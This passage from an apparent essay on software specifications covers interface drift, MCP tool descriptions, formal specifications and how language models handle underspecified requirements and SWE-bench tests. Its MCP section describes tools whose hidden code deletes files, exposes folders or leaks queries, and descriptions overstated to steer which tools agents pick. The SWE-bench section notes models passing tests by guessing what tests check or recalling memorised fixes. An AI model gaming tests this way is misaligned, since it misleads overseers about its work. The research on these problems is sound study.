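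Teams can prevent much of this drift by generating the interface file from the code, or the code from the file, for each release. This keeps names and types consistent, but it doesn't correct outdated comments, such as "updated every minute" on a service that now updates every hour.

Users can also rely on behaviour that was never in the interface. Suppose the program for the prize draw becomes a web service whose schema specifies a list of integers without repeats. The numbers happen to arrive in order of entry, and the organiser relies on this to award the prizes. If a new version of the service returns them in ascending order, the response still matches the schema, but the best prize goes to whoever has the lowest customer number.

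If an interface has enough users, some of them will come to depend on anything it observably does, which programmers call Hyrum's law. The service's developers can't find these dependencies in the interface file, but they can ask their users or make the behaviour unreliable on purpose, as the designers of the language Go did when they randomised the order in which a program loops over a map. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that a library may change within hours or days of somebody starting to use it, so unwritten assumptions that were true at the start can later fail.

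### Tool descriptions for AI agents

An AI agent looks up share prices or searches files by calling other programs, known as tools. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic proposed. For each tool, a server gives the agent a name, a schema for the arguments and a prose description. The model cannot inspect the tool's code, so it chooses a tool and fills in the arguments using only this information. The schema determines which calls are well-formed, while the description has to explain when to use the tool and what else it may do.

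The schema is no help if the description is wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, illustrate this with a tool whose description is "Search local files by name". Several different programs could be behind it:

| What the code does | What the description gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Searches cloud storage as well | It omits a function |
| Deletes the file | It describes a different task |
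| Makes the folder accessible to everyone, then searches | It omits a lasting change |
| Searches, and sends the query to a remote server | It omits a leak of data |

All of these programs can take the same argument, a file name, so the same schema fits them all.

Shi and colleagues count a tool as inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

Φ is the tool's function and Ψ is the set of its side effects, and each has a described and an actual version. The described function must match the actual one exactly. The description must include every actual side effect, but it may also list some that never occur.

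They extracted 19,200 pairs of descriptions and code from 2,214 servers and had an AI model compare them. Because a model's answer can depend on the wording of the question, they asked it both whether each description was consistent with the code and whether it was inconsistent, and added a step to resolve conflicting answers. About 1,900 of the pairs (9.93%) were inconsistent. A small share of the servers accounted for most of these, and the most common fault was a description that promised more than the code could do. Some developers may have meant to mislead, while others may have changed the code and forgotten to update the description, the same drift as in the thruster program.

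A description can also be true but leave out something the model needs. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, give the example of a tool for historical share prices. Its description offered a choice between a "period" and "start and end", but did not name the last two as arguments or specify a date format. When asked what happened around last March, a model would use the period and request several years of prices, which was valid but slow and expensive. Another version of the tool added explicit arguments, `start_date` and `end_date`, with the format yyyy-mm-dd, and the model began to request only the dates it needed. The new arguments are in the machine-readable part of the interface. JSON Schema can also mark a text field as a date, though under recent versions of the standard validators don't have to enforce this.

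Hasan and colleagues then used an AI model to rate the descriptions of 856 tools against a list of six components that a good description should have. They found that 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect and 56% left the tool's purpose unclear. The first figure is high mostly because the list is demanding. For instance, a description without a section on limitations counts as defective, even if the limitations are obvious. The 56% is more worrying, because a model is unlikely to use a tool well if the tool's purpose is unclear.

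Completing the descriptions raised agents' success rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but agents also took 67% more steps, and performance got worse in about one case in six. Shorter descriptions often worked just as well. A description goes into the model's input with the user's request, so it works partly as a specification and partly as an instruction. Extra detail that would be harmless in a manual can therefore lead the model to take extra steps.

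*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, covered 10,831 MCP servers. It counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 2,972 in which it left out when to use the tool, and 3,093 in which it left out what the tool returns. A small model, GPT-4o mini, identified the types of defect, and it isn't always clear whether the counts refer to servers or to individual tools, so they are more reliable for showing which defects are common than for showing how common they are. Giving a parameter the wrong meaning repeats the orbiter's error, because the value has the right type and passes the schema even though it is misinterpreted.

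Descriptions also influence which tool a model picks. When Wang and colleagues offered a model functionally equivalent servers, the one whose description met their standard got 72% of the selections, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, by Faghih, Wang and colleagues, reports that some edits to a tool's description were enough to drastically increase its use when it competed with alternatives. A developer who wants more agents to call a tool therefore has a reason to overstate what it does, which may partly explain why Shi and colleagues found overstated descriptions so often. Shi and colleagues propose that the registries that list MCP servers check each description against the code before accepting it. The registries would have to repeat the check with every update, because the code can change after approval while the description stays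 the same.

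## What formal specifications settle and what they still miss

A JSON Schema can require the prize-draw service to return integers without repeats, but it can't express which integers belong in the list. A formal specification can express this, because its language has a mathematically defined meaning and lets the author relate the output to the input. Writing one forces the author to answer questions she could skip in prose, but she can still answer them wrongly or leave something out.

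### Breaking a text into lines

In 1969 the computer scientist Peter Naur published a small program for breaking a text into lines, with a proof that it was correct. He described the task in three rules. The program may start a new line only where the text has a blank or a newline, it must fill each line as far as possible, and no line may exceed a fixed number of characters. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, who were defending the value of testing, later found seven errors in the program. They blamed the errors partly on Naur's description and carefully wrote a new one, which was four times as long.

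*On formalism in specifications*, a blog post, tells this story as background to a paper of the same name, in which Meyer (1985) criticized the longer description. He listed "seven sins of the specifier" and found most of them in it. The sins include *silence*, which is an omission, *noise*, which is text that carries no relevant information, and *overspecification*, which describes a possible solution instead of the problem. The description also arguably contradicts itself, since it treats the input as a stream of characters in one place and as a sequence of words in another. And it requires the output to be right up to the point of an error, which could mean the last acceptable letter or the end of the last acceptable word.

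Meyer stated the problem in mathematics instead, and explains in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (2018) that anyone who does this soon notices that the problem doesn't always have a solution. If MAXPOS is 6 and the text contains "breakfast", the first rule forbids splitting the word and the third forbids leaving it whole. Naur's prose doesn't mention the case. A specifier who wants to prove that a correct output exists has to exclude long words or decide what happens to them. Meyer decided that the program should print "breakf" and report an error. Goodenough and Gerhart had noticed the same omission without mathematics, so a careful reader can find it, but a failed proof is harder to overlook than a gap in prose.

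Meyer then translated his formulas back into English, completing a round trip he calls a "formal picnic". The result is twice as long as Naur's description and half as long as the one by Goodenough and Gerhart. It sounds a little odd, with conditions such as "Any MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters include a newline", but people who don't read mathematics can check it.

The picnic also changed the problem slightly. Naur wanted each line filled as far as possible, while Meyer's version asks for the smallest number of newlines. With MAXPOS at 6, the text "aa bb cc" can come out in two ways:

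```
aa bb        aa
cc           bb cc
```

Both layouts have one newline, so they satisfy Meyer's conditions. Naur's second rule allows only the one on the left, because "bb" still fits on the first line. Meyer may not have minded the difference, but a customer who wanted lines filled from the top would find that requirement missing from his specification, even though it is the more precise of the two texts.

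Meyer recommends keeping the prose short and leaving special cases to the mathematics. A commenter on the blog post objects that many people given both will ignore the mathematics and work from the prose without noticing its ambiguities.

### English that a tool can translate

Sentence templates such as EARS are a middle ground between ordinary prose and formal specifications, but they leave phrases like "remove duplicates" ambiguous. NASA's FRET goes further by also fixing what the connecting words mean. People write requirements in a restricted English, and the tool translates them into temporal logic.

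Such a tool has to fix one meaning wherever the practitioners who read conditional sentences disagreed. In "When the system detects an error, it shall show a message", the message could be required at the same moment, at the next moment, or at some point. If the language has separate words for these, the author can pick the one she wants. But a colleague who sees only the English sentence may not know that "when" has an official meaning, and may read it as he always has. The resulting formula also treats "error" and "message" as undefined names, so somebody still has to decide whether a low battery counts as an error.

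People without training in logic can work with a formal language if they get enough guidance. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a system with a guided interface that lets users ask questions in temporal logic about the behaviour of an AI agent driving among other cars. Participants understood the queries and got better with practice, though some mixed up whether the agent was behind another car or in front of it, and some ignored the part of the interface for constraints. These users could explore the system while they worked, and a badly chosen question did little harm, but someone writing a requirement may not see the result of a mistake until the program exists.

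### A postcondition with two gaps

Lahiri gives a formal version of "remove duplicates" for people who, like the organiser, want repeated numbers gone altogether. Slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```python
once = [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
assert all(n in once for n in result)
assert all(n in result for n in once)
```

The first condition requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The second requires every such input number to be in the result. Together they settle the ambiguity in the English, but for the input [1,2,3,2,4] they accept more than one list:

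| Output | First condition | Second condition | In the prize draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] | Holds | Holds | What the organiser wants |
| [1,2,3,4] | Fails | Holds | Customer 2, who entered twice, is still in |
| [3,4] | Holds | Fails | Customer 1 is missing |
| [1,1,3,4] | Holds | Holds | Customer 1 has two tickets |
| [4,3,1] | Holds | Holds | The last entrant gets the best prize |

In the fourth row, a specification for removing duplicates accepts a list that contains a duplicate. Both conditions are unambiguous, but neither limits how often a number may occur in the result.

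One line closes both gaps:

```python
assert result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

This is the organiser's program with `assert result ==` in front of it. The assertion would fail if the developer had written something else in the program, but it would pass if the developer had misunderstood her and used the same expression in both the program and the assertion.

The single line is also too strict for some people. A *sound* specification accepts every behaviour the user would accept, and a *complete* specification rejects every behaviour she would reject. For the organiser, Lahiri's postcondition is sound but incomplete, and the single line is both sound and complete. For somebody who doesn't care about the order, the single line is unsound, because it rejects [4,3,1], which she would accept. So one can't tell whether a specification is sound or complete without knowing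 what the user wants.

### Altering correct outputs

Experts can overlook a gap even when they are grading specifications. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examines a specification in Dafny for finding the elements that two arrays share. It has two postconditions. The result must not contain repeats, and every element must satisfy

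x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a and x ∈ b

Misu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the specification, then reviewed it themselves and rated it strong. But an empty list satisfies it whatever the arrays contain, because the list has no element that could break the rule. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass verification. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ fixes this by also requiring every shared element to be in the result.

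Lahiri found the gap with a procedure that needs only some inputs with their correct outputs, and no program. It first checks whether the specification accepts the correct outputs, which is the test for soundness. Then it alters each output, for instance by dropping an element or inserting a random one, and counts how many altered outputs the specification rejects:

completeness score = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried

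Because Dafny specifications can contain statements about all numbers, which a computer can't check by running them, a theorem prover decides each case.

One test has the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] and the correct output [4,5]. Suppose the procedure produces the altered outputs [4], [5], [6,4,5], [4,9,5] and [4,5,10]. Four possible specifications then score as follows:

| Specification | Accepts [4,5]? | Altered outputs rejected | Score |
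|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | Yes | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| ⇒, no repeats (rated strong) | Yes | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| ⇔, no repeats | Yes | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| ⇔, no repeats, ascending order | Yes | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |

The second row shows the score Lahiri reports, and the accepted outputs are [4] and [5]. The last specification is unsound because it would reject [5,4], which Lahiri considers just as good an answer as [4,5]. It still gets a full score because the test contains only [4,5].

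Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. With a few exceptions, those that Misu and colleagues had rated strong scored above 0.66 and those they had rated weak scored below. Besides the rating for the shared-elements specification, at least two other strong ratings were too generous. One specification, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result, so a program that always answered "a billion" would satisfy it for most lists. The tool also rejected a few correct specifications because somebody had copied the expected outputs wrongly and entered 25 as the cube of 5.

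The score depends on which alterations one tries. Take the two-condition postcondition for the prize draw and its correct output [1,3,4], and suppose the procedure drops a number twice and three times inserts a random number from 1 to 10. The postcondition rejects both shortened lists. It accepts a longer one only if the inserted number is 1, 3 or 4, so the chance that all three insertions miss the gap is

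0.7³ ≈ 0.34

The postcondition would get a perfect score about a third of the time. The procedure never reorders a list, so it can't detect that [4,3,1] also passes. Adding a reordering step would help the organiser, but it would lower the ⇔ specification's score for correctly accepting [5,4]. Whoever chooses the alterations has to know which of them are mistakes, and that again depends on intent.

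*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) instead presents a tool that makes a small change to a verified Dafny program, such as deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. The paper's opening example is also a program that finds shared elements, and its specification uses ⇒ where it needs ⇔. When the `if` block is deleted, the program always returns an empty list, and the verifier still accepts it.

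They applied the tool to 794 programs and examined 284 of the changed programs that had survived. These led them to five weak specifications, or about one for every 241 lines of code. Many changes survive for harmless reasons, such as having no effect on what the program does, and a person has to sort these out. Unlike Lahiri's procedure, this one can't help until the program is finished.

### Can people check a formal specification by reading it?

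The customer could in principle find such gaps herself, if she could read the specification. Most customers can't, but even programmers do badly.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) report an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant received up to ten short functions, each with a plain-English description and a postcondition, and judged whether the postcondition was correct in the sense of being sound, meaning that it never rejects a right answer. AI models had written the postconditions, and the researchers had checked which were correct.

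The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about what they would have achieved by tossing a coin. Suppose half of the postconditions that reach a reviewer are wrong. She accepts 74% of the right ones and 51% of the wrong ones, so the share of accepted postconditions that are right is

74 ÷ (74 + 51) ≈ 59%

compared with 50% before she looked. The programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Experience, including experience with writing assertions, made no detectable difference.

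The biggest difference came from another function that finds the elements two lists share. Of the people who saw the correct postcondition, 92% said it was correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the error. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the incorrect postcondition requires [1,1] when the right answer is [1]. Each of the 52 postconditions in the experiment got about 14 judgments, so the figures for a single one are rough. The correct postcondition was also incomplete. It requires a sorted list without repeats whose elements are in both inputs, so an empty list always satisfies it.

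An English comment on the postcondition did not improve accuracy overall, even when it was exactly right. Programmers who saw a comment that left out part of the postcondition were less accurate than those who saw an exact comment and more confident than those who saw none. In a follow-up with ten people who thought aloud, participants often compared the description and the postcondition phrase by phrase. This works when a phrase is missing, but the postcondition that demands [1,1] has a counterpart for every phrase, so programmers have to try an input with a repeated number to see what is wrong with it.

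Temporal logic seems to be at least as hard. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 adults, some from formal methods research groups and others from the general public, judged rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 game positions with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it at all. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to temporal logic's operators. Participants saw each one as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

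Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three answers would be expected to score 33%, but always answering "valid" would be expected to score 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants also leaned towards "valid". They were mostly right about the valid specifications but mostly wrong about those that let the blue team lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

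Checking that a specification meets its requirements is harder than understanding what its formulas say. A specification might make a robot fetch the flag and return home without forbidding it to run into an opponent on the way, and a participant could understand every word and still miss the omission. The task resembles checking by eye whether E, S ⊢ R, that is, whether the rules of the game (E) and the specification (S) together guarantee the requirements (R). A customer has to make the same kind of check when she signs off a specification.

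The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't have been the main problem, which weakens the hope that restricted English will let customers check a specification themselves. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or something similar, and none had tested this claim on anyone but its authors.

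Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, separate reading from writing. They ran several rounds of questions on linear temporal logic, with students who had just learned it and with researchers who had met it before:

| Group | Wrong when translating formulas into English | Wrong when translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
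| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

Each researcher answered only two of the writing questions, so the 28% comes from 58 answers. The students could check whether a formula was well-formed but were not supposed to use tools that would have shown them what it meant. Such tools might have prevented some of the errors.

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Somebody who wants the light to stay on for good once the door has opened needs the symbol □ ("at every moment") twice:

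□(door ⇒ □light)

The formula □(door ⇒ light) requires the light to be on whenever the door is open, but lets it go off once the door closes. Without the outer □, the formula applies only to the first moment, so the light may stay off if the door opens later. Students had trouble reading formulas with "until". "Red until Green" requires Green to come on eventually, but about half of the 57 students gave at least one answer suggesting that Red could stay on forever. In everyday English it arguably could, since a person who promises to wait until the bus comes hasn't promised that it will come.

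Greenman and colleagues started the project after a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake explaining temporal logic and nobody in the audience corrected it. People write formulas less reliably than they read them, and reviewers tend to approve what they read, so a formula with a missing □ has a fair chance of passing review, after which the tools will enforce it exactly as written.

### Faults in systems with proofs

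A proof shows that a program meets its specification on every possible input. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested and read the code of three distributed systems that came with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return wrong results.

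A study of formally verified distributed systems found bugs only in the parts the proofs did not cover. They were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network (quoted in Faria, 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety). The researchers spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the protocols, which the proofs covered, and found none.

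MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification can be wrong by guaranteeing too little or too much. The notes mention the question of whether a system carries out each request at most once. Suppose a customer's payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so her computer sends the request again. If the specification doesn't rule out carrying out a request twice, a system that charges her twice can still be proved correct. The faults in the shim layer are more like the worn-out damping in the turnstile, because the proof assumes that the surrounding code behaves in a way that it doesn't.

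None of the sixteen bugs found in the verified systems was a protocol bug, which is impressive. Fonseca and colleagues contrast this with the known bugs in unverified distributed systems. On the same mailing list, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that this is the wrong comparison. He would compare verified systems with systems checked by other techniques, and ask which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is fair, because teams with the time for machine-checked proofs could have spent it on testing, and the study can't show how reliable their software would then have been.

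### Comparing formal and informal development

Few experiments have had people build the same program with and without formal specifications. In one that Sobel and Clarkson published in 2002, twenty teams of undergraduates each wrote a program for scheduling elevators. Some teams first wrote specifications in first-order logic, which uses "for all" and "there exists", while the others did no formal analysis. The programs from the teams that wrote formal specifications were "far more correct".

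*Comments on Formal Methods Application*, a reply by Daniel Berry and Walter Tichy, welcomed the experiment because rigorous tests of formal methods are scarce, and pointed to an earlier, inconclusive case study by Pfleeger and Hatton. It also quotes a second finding by Sobel and Clarkson, that the formal-methods students had become better at solving complex problems. If so, it is hard to tell whether their elevator programs worked better because of the specifications or because the students had become better problem solvers. A fairer test would give the informal group equally demanding training in something else.

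Industry has much experience with formal specifications but few measurements of their effects. *Formal Methods in Industry* (Lecomte, Leuschel and colleagues, 2024) describes formal methods as widely applied, from gathering requirements onwards. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have reported that writing TLA+ specifications of their designs exposed serious bugs. Such reports show that the method can find bugs in real designs, but not how many of those bugs more testing or another review would have found. Companies also have less reason to write about projects where a specification turned up nothing.

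Antithesis, which sells testing, reported bugs in every implementation of Raft it had tested but still considers formal verification a great starting point. It thinks implementing such a protocol without a formal specification would produce many orders of magnitude more bugs. The company has little reason to favor a rival method, but this is an engineer's estimate, and nobody has counted the bugs. It also notes that formal specifications are rarely complete.

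The controlled evidence is therefore very thin. The experiments on reading show that people often misjudge formal specifications, but they don't test how often the same people would misjudge a prose version. The evidence on finished programs comes almost entirely from twenty student teams that wrote elevator programs. A better experiment would randomly assign experienced teams to the two methods, give them the same number of hours, and let the customer decide which behaviour counts as wrong. Judging the programs by the formal specification instead would miss every fault already in the specification.

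## What happens when an AI model reads the requirements

The organiser of the prize draw can also type "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" directly into a coding agent. This removes the analyst's document, which a developer could misread. But the agent still has to choose between [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4], and it has less context than someone who works in her shop.

### How a model fills a gap

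A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually one of the most likely. The probabilities depend on patterns in its training data and on the text it has received, including the request and any code the agent has opened. If similar requests in the training data mostly came with code that keeps one copy of each number, the model will probably write `dict.fromkeys`.

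Lahiri contrasts this with a human developer, who resolves such ambiguities through conversation and knowledge of the field. The model's pattern-matching has no grounding in what this particular user meant. The other reading also had some probability, but the organiser receives one finished program and no sign that there was a choice. She could run the request ten times and compare the results. But if the model chooses the common reading 95% of the time, the chance that all ten runs choose it is

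0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

and she would more likely than not conclude that her request was clear.

### Compared with a developer

A developer who has worked on a project for years knows things that nobody wrote down. Suppose the shop's database stores customer numbers as text because one branch used to issue numbers that began with a zero. The longtime developer remembers this, but a model with access only to the code may convert the numbers to integers as a cleanup, giving customers 012 and 12 the same number. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, a review of papers, talks and essays, makes the general point that generated code does not automatically respect hidden design decisions or the reasons behind them.

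The model can also search a whole repository in minutes and copy conventions that a new employee might take weeks to learn. It has wide general knowledge too. Most of the programmers who turned the bankruptcy statute into a web tool never came across the courts' standard for "undue hardship", but it is very probably in a current model's training data. The model might still not use the standard without a reminder.

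Models' guesses also vary less than people's. Anyone who compared a few of the 52 speeding programs would have noticed the open question. If all the programmers had asked the same model, most of the programs might have agreed, and the question would have been harder to notice.

Reviewers could still catch a wrong guess if they have time to look. Lahiri argues that AI produces code faster than people can review it, though he doesn't measure this. An invented example shows why it would matter. A team writes 1,000 lines a week containing ten misinterpretations, reviews all of it and catches half, so five get through. With an AI model, the team produces 5,000 lines a week containing 50 misinterpretations, but the reviewers still have time for only 1,000. They catch five, so 45 get through, which is nine times as many as before, while the amount of code is only five times as large.

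Taking people out of the chain does remove some hand-offs. In the earlier illustration, a detail survived each of four hand-offs with probability 0.9 and reached the program with probability 0.66. If the organiser writes the prompt herself, three hand-offs remain, from her intent to the prompt, from the prompt to the model's interpretation, and from there to the code. The probability rises to 0.9³, or about 0.73. However, a good analyst asks about things the customer would not have mentioned. If the first hand-off preserves only 75% of the details without those questions, the result is

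0.75 × 0.9² ≈ 0.61

which is worse than before. She breaks even at 81%. So the loss moves to the prompt, and whether it also shrinks depends on how well she can describe what she wants without help. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same customers' requests to developers and to models.

### What the prompt leaves out

Models guess many unstated requirements correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested models on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. They wrote prompts that stated ten of these and checked the answers against all 20. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, so the exact figures are out of date.

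In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. Learned defaults would produce this pattern, since nearly every answer needs a sensible layout but few trips need a visa reminder. The organiser's wish to keep the numbers in order of entry looks like one of these less common needs.

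Developers were not good at predicting which requirements they had to state. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from existing prompts, and the models could guess 65.2% of those requirements when the prompt left them out.

A correct guess may also not last. With the same prompts, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to give answers that were easy to skim. When a new version replaced an old one, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. A developer who tested her program in May and changed nothing would have had no reason to test it again in August.

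Stating every requirement in the prompt worked poorly. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average, missing about three per answer, and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some of the requirements conflicted with each other, but many of those the models met less often had no obvious conflict. For Llama 3.3, an automatic search for the requirements worth stating shortened the prompts by more than 40% and raised accuracy by 3.8%.

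Yang and colleagues kept every requirement that at least one of three annotators found important, and none came from a real customer. This selection favours wishes that many people share, so someone with unusual wishes should expect a figure below 41.1%. The three tasks produce text, and results for code might differ.

### Requirements that arrive in pieces

Most people don't state all their requirements in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later turns, the user reveals how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt.

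Fifteen models scored an average of 39% lower across six kinds of task when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages rather than in a single message. Rewording the instruction into pieces was not the main cause, because the models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces in one message. They tended to offer a complete answer too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then to build on that answer when the details arrived. A model's best runs were only moderately worse than with the original instruction, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

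*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticises the experiment because its simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, and reports that rewriting the user's messages recovered a substantial part of the loss. A real customer who saw the wrong answer might well protest. But real customers also change their minds, and Laban suspects that this makes the losses larger in practice, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The same article reports that he repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

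Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted the same tasks for newer models. On writing code, most of the loss had gone:

| Model | Tested by | Correct with one message | Correct with one piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Laban and colleagues, 2025 | 78% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | Laban and colleagues, 2025 | 97% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Laban and colleagues, 2025 | 97% | 68% |
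| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 97% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 96% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 99% | 99% |

The improvement is probably real, because the newer test was stricter. Laban and colleagues stopped a conversation as soon as the model gave a right answer, while Chen and colleagues scored only the model's last answer.

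Database queries showed no such improvement. The three newer models in the table got 94% to 99% of them right from a single message, but only 42% to 43% when the request came in pieces. Five of the eight models in the main comparison, including an open model with 26 billion parameters, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly unless the set-up itself limited the score, perhaps because some conversations never made the request fully clear. Chen and colleagues did not test the pieces together in one message, which would have shown whether this was the cause.

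They also tested conversations in which the user suggests a change and then rejects it. In the prize draw, the organiser might write "Maybe they should keep one entry", and then "No, leave them out." Across the eight models and four kinds of task, average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4% after such an exchange. The rejected change appeared in about 60% of the answers that became wrong.

In the coding tasks, two questions about the function's name lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score from 88% to 58% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 99% to 68%, even though they didn't change the task. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by only one point. The scoring requires the exact name, so some of the failed programs may have worked correctly under a different name.

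These coding tasks are short exercises. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. Simulated users revised details and switched tasks before arriving at the original request, so the original tests could still judge the result. GPT 5.5's score fell from 86% to 80% (three problems), Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 86% to 84% (one problem), and GPT 5.2's from 80% to 62%. Three models scored zero. At least one of them, GPT 5.1, easily used up its 100 tool calls per turn, and when a model runs out of calls, its score is little evidence of whether it understood the request.

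An AI model can also break working code over a long conversation. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, over eight rounds of requests. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct, and later rounds rarely restored it. Requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input caused most of these losses. Newer models may do better.

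### When the text and the tests disagree

SWE-bench is also a natural experiment in specification loss, because the model works from a prose description of each task but must pass separate tests that it cannot see. The description is the original problem report, and the project's developers wrote the tests for their own fix. For the Verified set, experts reviewed 1,699 problems and selected 500 that they considered fair.

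OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The share across the whole benchmark may be much lower, because the auditors chose problems that o3 often failed, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

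In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the text doesn't mention. For example, one user of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, wanted its diagrams to show the types that programmers declare. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers happened to write as part of their fix. A program that draws the right diagrams without a function of that name fails. The user would presumably have accepted that program, so these tests are an unsound specification.

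In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the text didn't mention. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three reported problems together, but the benchmark's text describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Here the developers did want the extra behaviour, so the tests recorded part of their intent that the text left out.

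In its summary, OpenAI attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct work, but in its detailed account it attributes the faults to "test design and/or problem description". In a later audit, it renamed the second category from "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts", which moves the fault from the tests to the text. Both names are defensible, because the SymPy tests require work that the developers wanted but the text doesn't specify.

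GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem's text doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning includes a note that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1, so this information was evidently in its training data. A model can therefore have learned some of a project's history if the project is famous and its history public, but that won't help the organiser. Such memory may also have raised the scores of the models that Tack and colleagues tested on the same collection, because a model that remembers the fix depends less on what the user says.

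OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Besides strict tests and underspecified prompts, they found prompts that pointed towards the wrong behaviour and tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Weak coverage was the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of all the tasks, or about 69.

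By then, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of these successes were on broken tasks. Weak tests can explain at most about 69 of those. In the remaining 36 or more, the model passed despite a misleading or incomplete text or an overly strict test. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or seen the original fix in training, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly.

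OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It says the mismatches arose because people wrote these reports and tests for other developers, with whom they often discussed a problem at length, so the text alone never had to convey everything they wanted.

### Passing the check without doing the task

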